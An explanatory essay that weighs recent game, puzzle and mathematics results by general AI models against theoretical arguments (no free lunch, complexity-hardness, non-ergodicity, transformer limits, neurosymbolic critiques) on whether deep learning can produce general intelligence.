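General models have done better at NetHack, a dungeon game in which a character's death ends the run. Neural networks had done poorly at it. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus report in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that, in a 2021 contest, programs built from hand-written rules had a median score more than four times that of neural ones. Language models did no better at first. In BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, the best model averaged 1.57 per cent on NetHack, where 100 per cent means finishing the game.

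GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In January, Kenny (2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*) had believed that success would need a carefully handmade "harness", the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. Astra came with no NetHack interface and built the harness itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Astra added structure to the text on the screen, grouped moves into batches, used small programs for tedious actions, and kept its memory in files. It could also consult outside material, including the game's source code. Three attempts are too few to establish how often it would win.

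Google DeepMind researchers gave a team of models a similar job in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building in a world of blocks. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, and assigned no roles. The agents talked through the game's chat and shared a memory. They wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They spent about half of that time on the last stage, after reaching the dragon's world.

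The game was set to Easy, and the agents controlled it through Mineflayer, an existing library of commands for Minecraft bots, rather than from the picture on the screen. Still, earlier Minecraft systems had trained on recordings of play or relied on planners and skill libraries built for the game, and nobody wrote such tools for these agents.

### Is redesign still a human job?

AlphaZero's designers had to decide how to encode each game and what every output would mean. The NetHack and Minecraft runs show that a general model can now do much of this work. People still chose the goal, gave the model access to the game and, in Minecraft, supplied the library of commands.

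The StarCraft results show that a model can do the redesign and still produce a mediocre specialist. None of the three projects involved training a new neural network. Instead, the models wrote ordinary programs, or wrote tools and then played the game themselves. LoGos put a new skill into a network's weights, but people designed its examples, its rewards and the board diagram, and early versions without these did much worse.

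NetHack and Minecraft are also popular games, and the web is full of advice about them. A model trained on that advice starts with a large advantage over AlphaZero, which was given only the rules. A fairer test of generality would use tasks that the model's training data could not have covered.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is such a test. It consists of small games with no instructions, whereas earlier versions used puzzles with a few worked examples. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colours and a set of allowed actions. The player has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

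The score compares the number of actions the model uses on each level with the number people need when they first play it. A score of 100 per cent means the model completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human standard. A lower score can mean the model failed some levels or used too many actions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Foundation's two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table gives scores on games that are not public. Its last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results of the Foundation's annual contest.

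| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The adapter doesn't change the weights, so the difference between the columns comes from how much of its earlier thinking the model keeps. GPT-6 Astra showed the widest gap at the "low" setting for reasoning effort, scoring 17.5 per cent in the standard setup and 98.0 per cent with the adapter. The standard setup is partly a test of how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize still uses it because it is the same for every company's model, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass the test in that setup.

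Software around the model made a similar difference before Astra. Zeng and colleagues wrote a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games without Schema and 95.35 per cent with it. In July the model already had most of the abilities it needed, but people had to write the software that organised its work.

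By September, GPT-6 Astra was organising more of the work itself. It invented a compact notation for the state of each game and its own plans. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat and another to predict the guards' patrols.

Astra also learned quickly. The Foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. On the 25 public games, GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1 per cent fewer actions than people, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2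 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Smaller models have made progress too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, the system runs on a single graphics card without internet access, and it scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public ranking. It tests guesses about a game with short runs of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It never trains its weights on the test games. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a version of the system scored 87.22 per cent. Faisal reports that the contest's winner reached 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

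These results are strong evidence that deep learning can do more than repeat tasks from its training data. ARC Prize does not regard them as proof of AGI, because the games are small, always respond to an action in the same way and have a definite goal.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee good judgement in ordinary work, either. The same Chinese report that describes GPT-6.2 Astra's 100 per cent quotes early testers who found the model nearly unusable. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants.

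### Mathematical research

Unlike games, open problems in mathematics have no known solutions for a model to have read. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers, and that it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

Two larger results followed in the autumn. OpenAI produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. This puts precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Mowshowitz (2026)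 mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

General models have overtaken specialised ones on this kind of work. AlphaProof was a specialised system that learned to write formal proofs, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers everyday questions. Neither a specialised system nor a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

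Mathematics is a favourable subject for AI, though. A proof checker can determine whether each attempt is correct, both in training and in use, and the problem is already stated precisely. The Riemann proof was also joint work by Alpöge and Claude, so it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and that doing so takes the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning and exploration. The team is preparing a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. That distinction may be hard to draw, because a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for more than 160 years presumably needed some new ideas.

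### Robots

General models have demonstrated much less in the physical world. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes scores from AA-Robotics, an early version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. The scores compare language models only with each other, not with specialised robot controllers or people. The company is already adding harder tasks to the test.

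Planning is also the part of robotics that most resembles what language models do well. A model can identify the hole that matches a wooden shape and still fail to insert the shape, as DeepMind's RoboCat usually did in 2023 when using an unfamiliar arm. A language model's score on a planning test is no evidence that this problem has since been solved.

The main difficulty in training robots is getting enough practice. AlphaZero could play 21 million games of Go because a computer can simulate the game much faster than people can play it. If a robot needs a minute for each attempt at a task, a million attempts take almost two years. Practising with many robots at once or in simulation is faster, but a simulation has to model friction and soft materials accurately enough for the skill to carry over to a real robot.

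Writing programs does not fully solve this either. The Minecraft agents could write useful code because Mineflayer already supplied reliable commands for basic actions. A program for a physical robot has to handle problems such as a cup that slips or a drawer that sticks.

### Fast play

Large models are also slow. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a puzzle game in which the player moves through a 3D world, without a walkthrough. The game paused while the model computed its next moves, whereas a human player has to think while the game is running.

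Speed also limits general models in ordinary computer work. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is acceptable for filling in forms overnight, but tasks such as driving need an immediate response.

Specialised networks have for years had an advantage in tasks that need fast decisions, because a small network can choose a move in a fraction of a second. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could respond quickly too. A large model can avoid the delay by writing a fast program in advance, as StarSkirmish requires. But the best result there against the top human-written bots was 7 per cent.

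General models struggle with long games even without time pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but it spent several of those hours growing potatoes after a monster blew it up.

### Learning from little experience

Whether general models still learn less efficiently than people depends on whether pre-training is counted. GPT-6 Astra needs about half as many actions as a person within an ARC-AGI-3 game, but it starts the game with everything it learned in pre-training.

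Networks trained from scratch show how much that preparation contributes. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles and no other data. It solved 44 per cent of the original ARC puzzles and 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public ranking. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, which was on a different set of puzzles, but far below the 2026 winner's 91.25 per cent.

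Learning from little data has improved a great deal, but the best results still depend on large pre-trained models. People don't start from nothing either, since they come to the puzzles with years of experience seeing and handling objects. Comparing models with people therefore means comparing two kinds of preparation, and nobody has a good way to measure both on the same scale.

Go allows a rougher but more direct comparison. At 150 moves per game, someone who played ten games a day would take about 18 years to see the 10 million positions in LoGos's training data. That is not vastly more than a professional's experience. But the training data also included KataGo's analysis of every position, and KataGo had learned from far more games than any person could play.

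## Does any mathematical result rule out general intelligence by deep learning?

Several researchers believe they have a proof, or something close to one, that deep learning can never produce general intelligence. If such a proof were valid, high scores on games and mathematics problems could not overturn it. Few of these researchers dispute that a large enough network could represent intelligent behaviour, which the universal approximation theorem makes hard to deny. Most argue that no network could learn such behaviour.

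### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published a "no free lunch" theorem about learning from examples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the theorem as showing that every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of sorting inputs into two classes.

An example with three points shows why. If each point is labeled 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the labels of points 1 and 2 and has to guess the label of point 3. One learner copies the label of point 2, and another guesses the opposite label.

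| Labels of points 1 and 2 | Possible labels of point 3 | Copying learner's guess | Opposite learner's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, each learner is right for one of the two possible functions, so both get four out of eight. A cleverer rule would do no better, because the labels of points 1 and 2 contain no information about point 3 when all eight functions are equally likely.

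The common inference from the theorem, that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, depends on treating all functions as equally likely. If the label can change at most once between point 1 and point 3, only six functions remain. The copying learner is right for four of them and the opposite learner for two.

Almost all possible functions are noise. Goldblum and colleagues measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Fewer than two in a million strings of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. The labels in real datasets are far more regular. If a network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on each of 10,000 two-class examples, a computer can store those labels in about 1,520 bits instead of 10,000, plus the bits needed to store the network. Goldblum and colleagues used this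 method to compress the labels of image collections and of most of the tables they tried. The compressed files were much smaller than the plain labels, even with the network included.

This regularity would not help a general learner if every subject had a different kind. To test this, they rearranged tables about topics such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements into "images", and trained networks designed for photos on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still found solutions simple enough to come with a guarantee of accuracy on new cases. The guarantee has this form:

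error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the length in bits of the compressed solution, n is the number of examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million examples, a solution of 10,000 bits and δ = 0.01, the error on new cases is at most 5.9 percentage points higher than the error in training. For a solution ten times as long, this limit rises to about 19 points.

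Language models are also biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that short formulas could generate, and the bias was stronger in larger versions. Even networks with random weights had some of this bias, so it does not come only from training on human text.

These experiments undermine the claim that different kinds of problems need different kinds of learners. They do not show that a photo network is the best choice for tables, and the guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution. The theorem also applies to people, who would do no better than chance on average across all possible functions. So it rules out a learner that is good at every conceivable problem, but not one as general as a person.

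### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue more specifically that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the computation it requires grows too fast for any computer as situations become more complex.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect perfect records of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Situations are strings of up to n bits. For each situation s, a set Bₛ contains the human-like behaviours, out of a larger set B of possible ones. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, for which

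Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

|Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose there are four possible behaviours and one is human-like. With n = 100 and d = 2, a program that picks the right one 25.01 per cent of the time is good enough. The method may even fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

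The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample inputs labeled 0 or 1 and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that telling the two cases apart is extremely hard.

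Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could run it many times on samples from the puzzle and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best program beat chance, a short program that predicts every label would exist, and otherwise none would. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" of a human mind.

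The problem lies in giving the method samples from the puzzle. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, while the proof requires one that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate. A method could be excellent at the first job and still be useless on the puzzle.

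The same proof would show that computers cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which they learn easily, because its mathematics uses nothing specific to people. The proof establishes only that every fast learner fails on some data. To extend this to people, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that it is among the hard cases. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is among the easy cases.

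Van Rooij and colleagues say the real task must be even harder than their version, because Dr Ingenia has perfect data. But their version is harder in another respect, because the data can follow any pattern. So its difficulty isn't a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

Some human behaviour is unpredictable. A person can encrypt a message with pen and paper using a secret random key, and no learner, human or machine, could predict the result without the key. This example therefore doesn't show that machines are less capable than people. If the data included the key and the intermediate steps, a machine could learn the procedure.

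Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the standard in their theorem, which is only slightly better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with how well language models predict text, although completing a passage is only one kind of human behaviour. In 2019, GPT-2 chose the right last word for 53 per cent of passages, whereas random guesses from its vocabulary would almost never have been right.

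Children are another difficulty for the argument. A child learns human-like behaviour within a few years, with the help of a brain that evolution shaped for such learning. Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one with equally helpful starting assumptions. If the theorem showed that no practical method could learn how people behave, it would seem to imply that children couldn't learn it either.

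The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument about the frame problem, the problem of working out which facts matter when something changes. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that solving it exactly is intractable in general, but that Fodor did not claim people always solve it exactly. A machine would not need an exact solution to cope as well as people do.

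### What the hardness proof assumes

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues also depends on an unproven assumption. Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

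Hirahara used a construction that makes random choices to prove that the puzzle is NP-hard. This means the puzzle has no fast algorithm if we assume that some problems in NP have none, even one that can make random choices. Most experts believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it. The assumption is slightly stronger than the better-known conjecture that P and NP are different.

The proof doesn't depend on the exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. According to that hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof in Lean. Anthropic published its own version in *A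 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithms take less than exponential time, but they are not necessarily fast in the sense above. For example, 2 to the power √n grows more slowly than any exponential, but at n = 10,000 it is about 10³⁰, while n³ is 10¹². Whether P equals NP remains open, and the refutation does not contradict the assumption that the theorem needs.

The refutation does weaken one interpretation of the theorem, Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that scaling up would take "astronomical" resources. NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential growth, and the hypothesis was a standard reason for expecting it.

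The limit K on the program's length matters more. In Hirahara's hard cases, the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Hirahara notes that ordinary algebra easily finds a rule that fits, and that the hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work. A list of the relevant positions takes about n bits, roughly the length of one input, so these cases are hard only when K is smaller than that.

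Real networks are usually much larger than their inputs. Gato, a small model by current standards, had 1.2 billion weights but could take in at most 1,024 image patches at once, or about 6 million bits. Hirahara's theorem doesn't establish that it is hard to learn programs this long. Other results do, if certain codes are unbreakable, but they too concern specially constructed data, not human behaviour.

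Guerzhoy's 2026 paper adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a practical amount of time, then the appearance of people on Earth was an extraordinary fluke. Unless we accept that, either the task is practical or the assumption about NP is wrong. This argument is evidence against a general barrier to producing intelligence. It does not directly refute the theorem about Dr Ingenia, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour.

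### Non-ergodic systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because no sample of human behaviour can be adequate. They describe a person in natural and social surroundings as a complex system, with no fixed set of possible states and behaviour that depends on its history. They say such systems are non-ergodic. Machine learning has guarantees only when the cases a model is used on come from the same distribution as its training data, and they hold that a non-ergodic process never provides such data.

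A process is ergodic if the average over one long enough history equals the average across many histories at one time. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a bet from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5 per cent per round.

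If each player starts with 100 pounds, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36 pounds. The average is 110.25 pounds, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average to about 13,150 pounds, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence.

A forecaster who knew only the average would give most players bad advice. But someone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two multipliers and their probabilities, then calculate both the average and the typical result. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is too simple to show that real complex systems are regular. That is fair, but the example does show that a process can be non-ergodic and still learnable.

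A simpler example is a factory where half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Across all coins, heads come up half the time, but any single coin gives heads always or never, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner can still predict every later toss of a coin perfectly after seeing one toss.

Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that human behaviour is a stable function that a network could approximate, because behaviour changes with context. But the context can be part of the input, as with in-context learning, so one fixed function can give different replies to the same question in different contexts.

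The concern about changing data is still justified, because low error in training does not guarantee low error after the world changes. But failure is not certain. People regularly use old experience in new situations without any guarantee that it will work.

The argument also seems to rule out human learning, because a person's experience is a single, finite sample from the same changing world. Yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. An unrepresentative sample therefore doesn't make adequate behaviour impossible. They need to prove that something about brains is beyond any computer.

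They are materialists, and they accept that a computer could simulate a complex system if someone supplied the right equations and starting conditions. But they argue that nobody can obtain these for a brain, with its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good answer to the argument that AI must be feasible because brains obey physical laws, since a simulation can be possible in principle without anyone having a way to build it.

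But general intelligence does not require simulating a brain. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do or learn, and many different mechanisms might produce the same abilities. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain, and AlphaZero later learned to play without any records of human games. A general system would need to understand people well enough to work with them, but people do this without knowing the positions of one another's particles.

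Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests that are constantly renewed with material absent from their training data. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 partly test this prediction, and the best models now complete them more efficiently than typical people. However, these games have fixed rules, so they do not show how well models cope when the rules keep changing.

### Arguments from architecture

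Others argue that neural networks are the wrong kind of system for general intelligence, however much data they have. The physicist Roger Penrose based his argument on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so no ordinary computer could produce their thinking.

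The usual reply is that the statement is certain to be true only if the axioms are consistent, and nobody can be sure of that for a system as complicated as their own reasoning. A person or network that sometimes makes mistakes isn't a consistent set of axioms. If Penrose were right, the result would also rule out every other approach to AI on ordinary computers.

In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) calls neural networks "static function approximators" and argues that they cannot produce general intelligence at any scale, because they lack the structure needed for genuine understanding and cannot reorganise themselves. This is a conceptual argument, not a theorem, since "genuine understanding" has no agreed mathematical definition.

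It is true that a deployed network's weights normally stay fixed, but in-context learning still lets a language model take on new tasks.

The work of Kratsios and colleagues also makes it hard to argue that networks lack the capacity to reason. Their method converts a digital circuit into a network with about as many units as the circuit has gates. A network built this way to find shortest paths through a map, for example, needs a number of units that grows with the cube of the map's size. But an ordinary network of this kind uses each unit once per input, so a longer calculation needs a larger network.

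### Transformers with and without written-out steps

A transformer has the same limitation when it has to answer immediately. Every token passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, with realistic limits on numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. These circuits may be wide and may include majority-vote gates, but they cannot have more layers for longer inputs.

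Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone lists a long series of swaps and asks where the ball ends up. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is correct, no transformer of fixed depth can answer immediately for lists of every length. A deeper network can handle longer lists, but some lists will always be too long for it.

The limit disappears if the transformer may write down its steps, because every token it writes gives it another pass through its layers. Say the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 with 5, 1 with 5, and 3 with 4. After each swap, the model writes the ball's position, first "5", then "1", then "1" again. Each step requires only the last position and the next swap, so the same small calculation works for a list of any length that fits in the input.

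Merrill and Sabharwal later proved more generally that transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. This covers most of the algorithms people use in practice. People and conventional programs would also fail at problems outside this class on large enough inputs.

The result also explains why comparing language models with older text predictors can be misleading. An n-gram model predicts the next word using only a fixed number of preceding words, and Guerzhoy notes that it cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. A transformer that writes out its steps can represent the usual column-by-column method of addition. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments that seem to be about what language models can represent are about what they can learn.

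The theorem on written steps does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that a trained model will carry out the steps reliably. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without error. Checking intermediate results can raise that chance, as can writing a program and running it on a conventional computer, which executes each step exactly.

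## What are the arguments for and against deep learning as the route?

A language model that runs a program to check its arithmetic is no longer only a neural network, because ordinary code does part of the work. Most leading AI systems similarly combine a trained network with search, software tools, saved notes and code that manages the whole process. We need to decide whether such a system counts as deep learning before asking whether deep learning can lead to general intelligence.

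### The dispute over hybrid systems

The main alternative to neural networks is symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and a program draws conclusions from them. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes Cyc, one of the earliest attempts to write down common sense. Cyc began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million statements. It can combine "people love their children" with "seeing someone you love makes you smile" to conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. "Neurosymbolic" systems combine such rules with neural networks.

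Gary Marcus has argued for neurosymbolic AI for about 25 years. His *Deep Learning* (2018) recommended keeping neural networks as "one tool among many". More recently, his *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* counted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a vindication of this approach. Claude Code's leaked source code includes a 3,167-line component, much of it if-then rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He also counts AlphaProof and any language model that runs code, because the code performs an important part of the task. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) made the same point about the symbolic notes that Astra wrote to keep track of each ARC-AGI-3 game.

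Others still call these systems deep learning because their abilities come from training a network. A few thousand lines of if-then rules cannot write software, and nobody programmed Astra with a notation for games it had never seen.

The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the network and the software around it both matter. The Schema software greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing its network. But GPT-6 Astra later did far better than Sol in the standard setup, and it wrote its own tools when it could run code.

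Part of the dispute is about the word "symbolic". In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into AI, only to be overtaken by general methods that use large amounts of computation for search and learning. AlphaGo combined a network with a search through possible moves. Marcus would call that a hybrid because the search follows explicit rules, while Sutton would call it an example of his lesson because search is a general method that improves with more computation. Their substantive disagreement is about whether people should build in knowledge by hand. Sutton told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

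The leading systems all combine neural networks with ordinary software. The claim worth testing is therefore that a general system's abilities can come mainly from training the networks, not that networks need no other software.

Hand-built parts can help on problems that suit them. According to Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher quoted in Scientific American, a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions such as "is the rubber object behind the green object?" with 99 per cent accuracy. A system that recognises the objects with a network and reasons about them with rules needs a tenth as many, and with a hundredth as many it is still 92 per cent accurate. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a puzzle solver with no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035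 each. Combining it with the neural system that won the 2025 contest gave 31.53 per cent on the contest's ranking.

These are large savings in data and money, but they don't show that a general system needs hand-written rules. The best systems in the 2026 contest scored about 90 per cent. Everyday knowledge is also hard to write as rules because it has exceptions. For example, not all people love their children, and seeing something you love doesn't always make you smile. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the approach a starting point, not a panacea, and wants a system that can work out for itself which rules to use in a situation.

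### What the critics want instead

Five well-known critics think current systems lack something essential, but they propose quite different remedies.

| Critic | What is missing | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Judea Pearl | Knowledge of causes | Explicit models of what causes what |
| François Chollet (in 2017) | Generalisation far from the training data | Systems that learn programs |
| Gary Marcus | Abstract rules and reliable reasoning | Symbolic AI alongside networks |
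| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world | Networks that predict abstract features of what they see |
| Richard Sutton | Learning from experience | Networks that keep learning from the results of their actions |

LeCun and Sutton criticize today's language models, but both would still train neural networks. Even if they are both right, deep learning could still be the route to general intelligence.

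### Fitting data and understanding causes

Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, has dismissed deep learning's achievements as curve fitting. He objects that data about which things occur together isn't enough to predict what would happen if someone intervened. In Marcus's example, taller children know more words because they are older, not because they are taller.

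Suppose five-year-olds know 5,000 words and ten-year-olds know 20,000, whatever their height. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the tall children and 20 per cent of the short children are ten, and the rest are five. Tall children then know 17,000 words on average and short children 8,000. A network trained only on height and vocabulary would correctly predict 17,000 words for a tall child. But anyone who used it to predict the effect of a growth hormone would expect up to 9,000 extra words, even though the hormone would add none.

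More data on children's heights and vocabularies would not show whether height increases vocabulary, because the figures could be identical if it did. Recording the children's ages would help, since tall and short children of the same age know equally many words. But someone has to know to hold age constant. Pearl's methods can often calculate the effect of an intervention from ordinary data once a person has supplied a diagram of the causes.

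This is a sound argument about passive observation, and it applies equally to a person who only watches. It is much weaker as an argument against deep learning, because networks can also learn by acting. AlphaZero tried moves and learned from the results, and a model playing ARC-AGI-3 can find out what a button does only by pressing it. Language models also learn from written accounts of experiments that people have done. The objection is still strong where nobody has done the experiment and trying things out is slow or dangerous, as in much of medicine and economics. Human scientists face the same difficulty, but they have more practice in designing experiments.

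### Does deep learning only interpolate?

Rohrer made an early version of the next objection in *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, from AGI-16, a 2016 conference on general intelligence. Rohrer argued that existing networks map one set of inputs to one action, while people switch between contexts. For example, a self-driving car trained in the United States would need more than a five-minute lesson to drive in Britain. Rohrer added that the planning in Go programs came from tree search, not the network.

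The context can be part of the input, as with Gato's prompts, so a network trained in both America and Britain can learn to keep left when its input indicates Britain. Language models can also follow a new rule just from reading it. But knowing a rule is different from having the skill to apply it, so a network trained to drive only on American roads might not drive safely in London even if it were given the text of the British highway code.

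Chollet made a more detailed argument in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the blog of Keras, his software library. He wrote that a trained network is a chain of smooth transformations, so it can learn only smooth mappings, and only where it has dense examples. He called this "local generalization". He argued that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

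Chollet drew the testable conclusion that nobody could train a network to read a product description and produce the source code, even with millions of descriptions paired with code that engineers had written for them. He wrote that reasoning, long-term planning and the scientific method were also out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw ...", and that adding layers would not solve the basic problem.

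Chollet's prediction about programming was wrong. Writing software from a description is now one of the main uses of language models, and the models that do it are still chains of smooth transformations trained by gradient descent. Chollet was writing about the techniques of 2017, a month before the transformer appeared, but he based his prediction on properties that transformers share with earlier networks, so it applied to them too. He was more accurate about the remedy. He suggested that computer programs were a good medium for abstract reasoning, and the best systems now write programs to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

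Marcus tested a similar idea in 1997 with small networks. He trained them to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. They usually repeated new even numbers correctly, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14.

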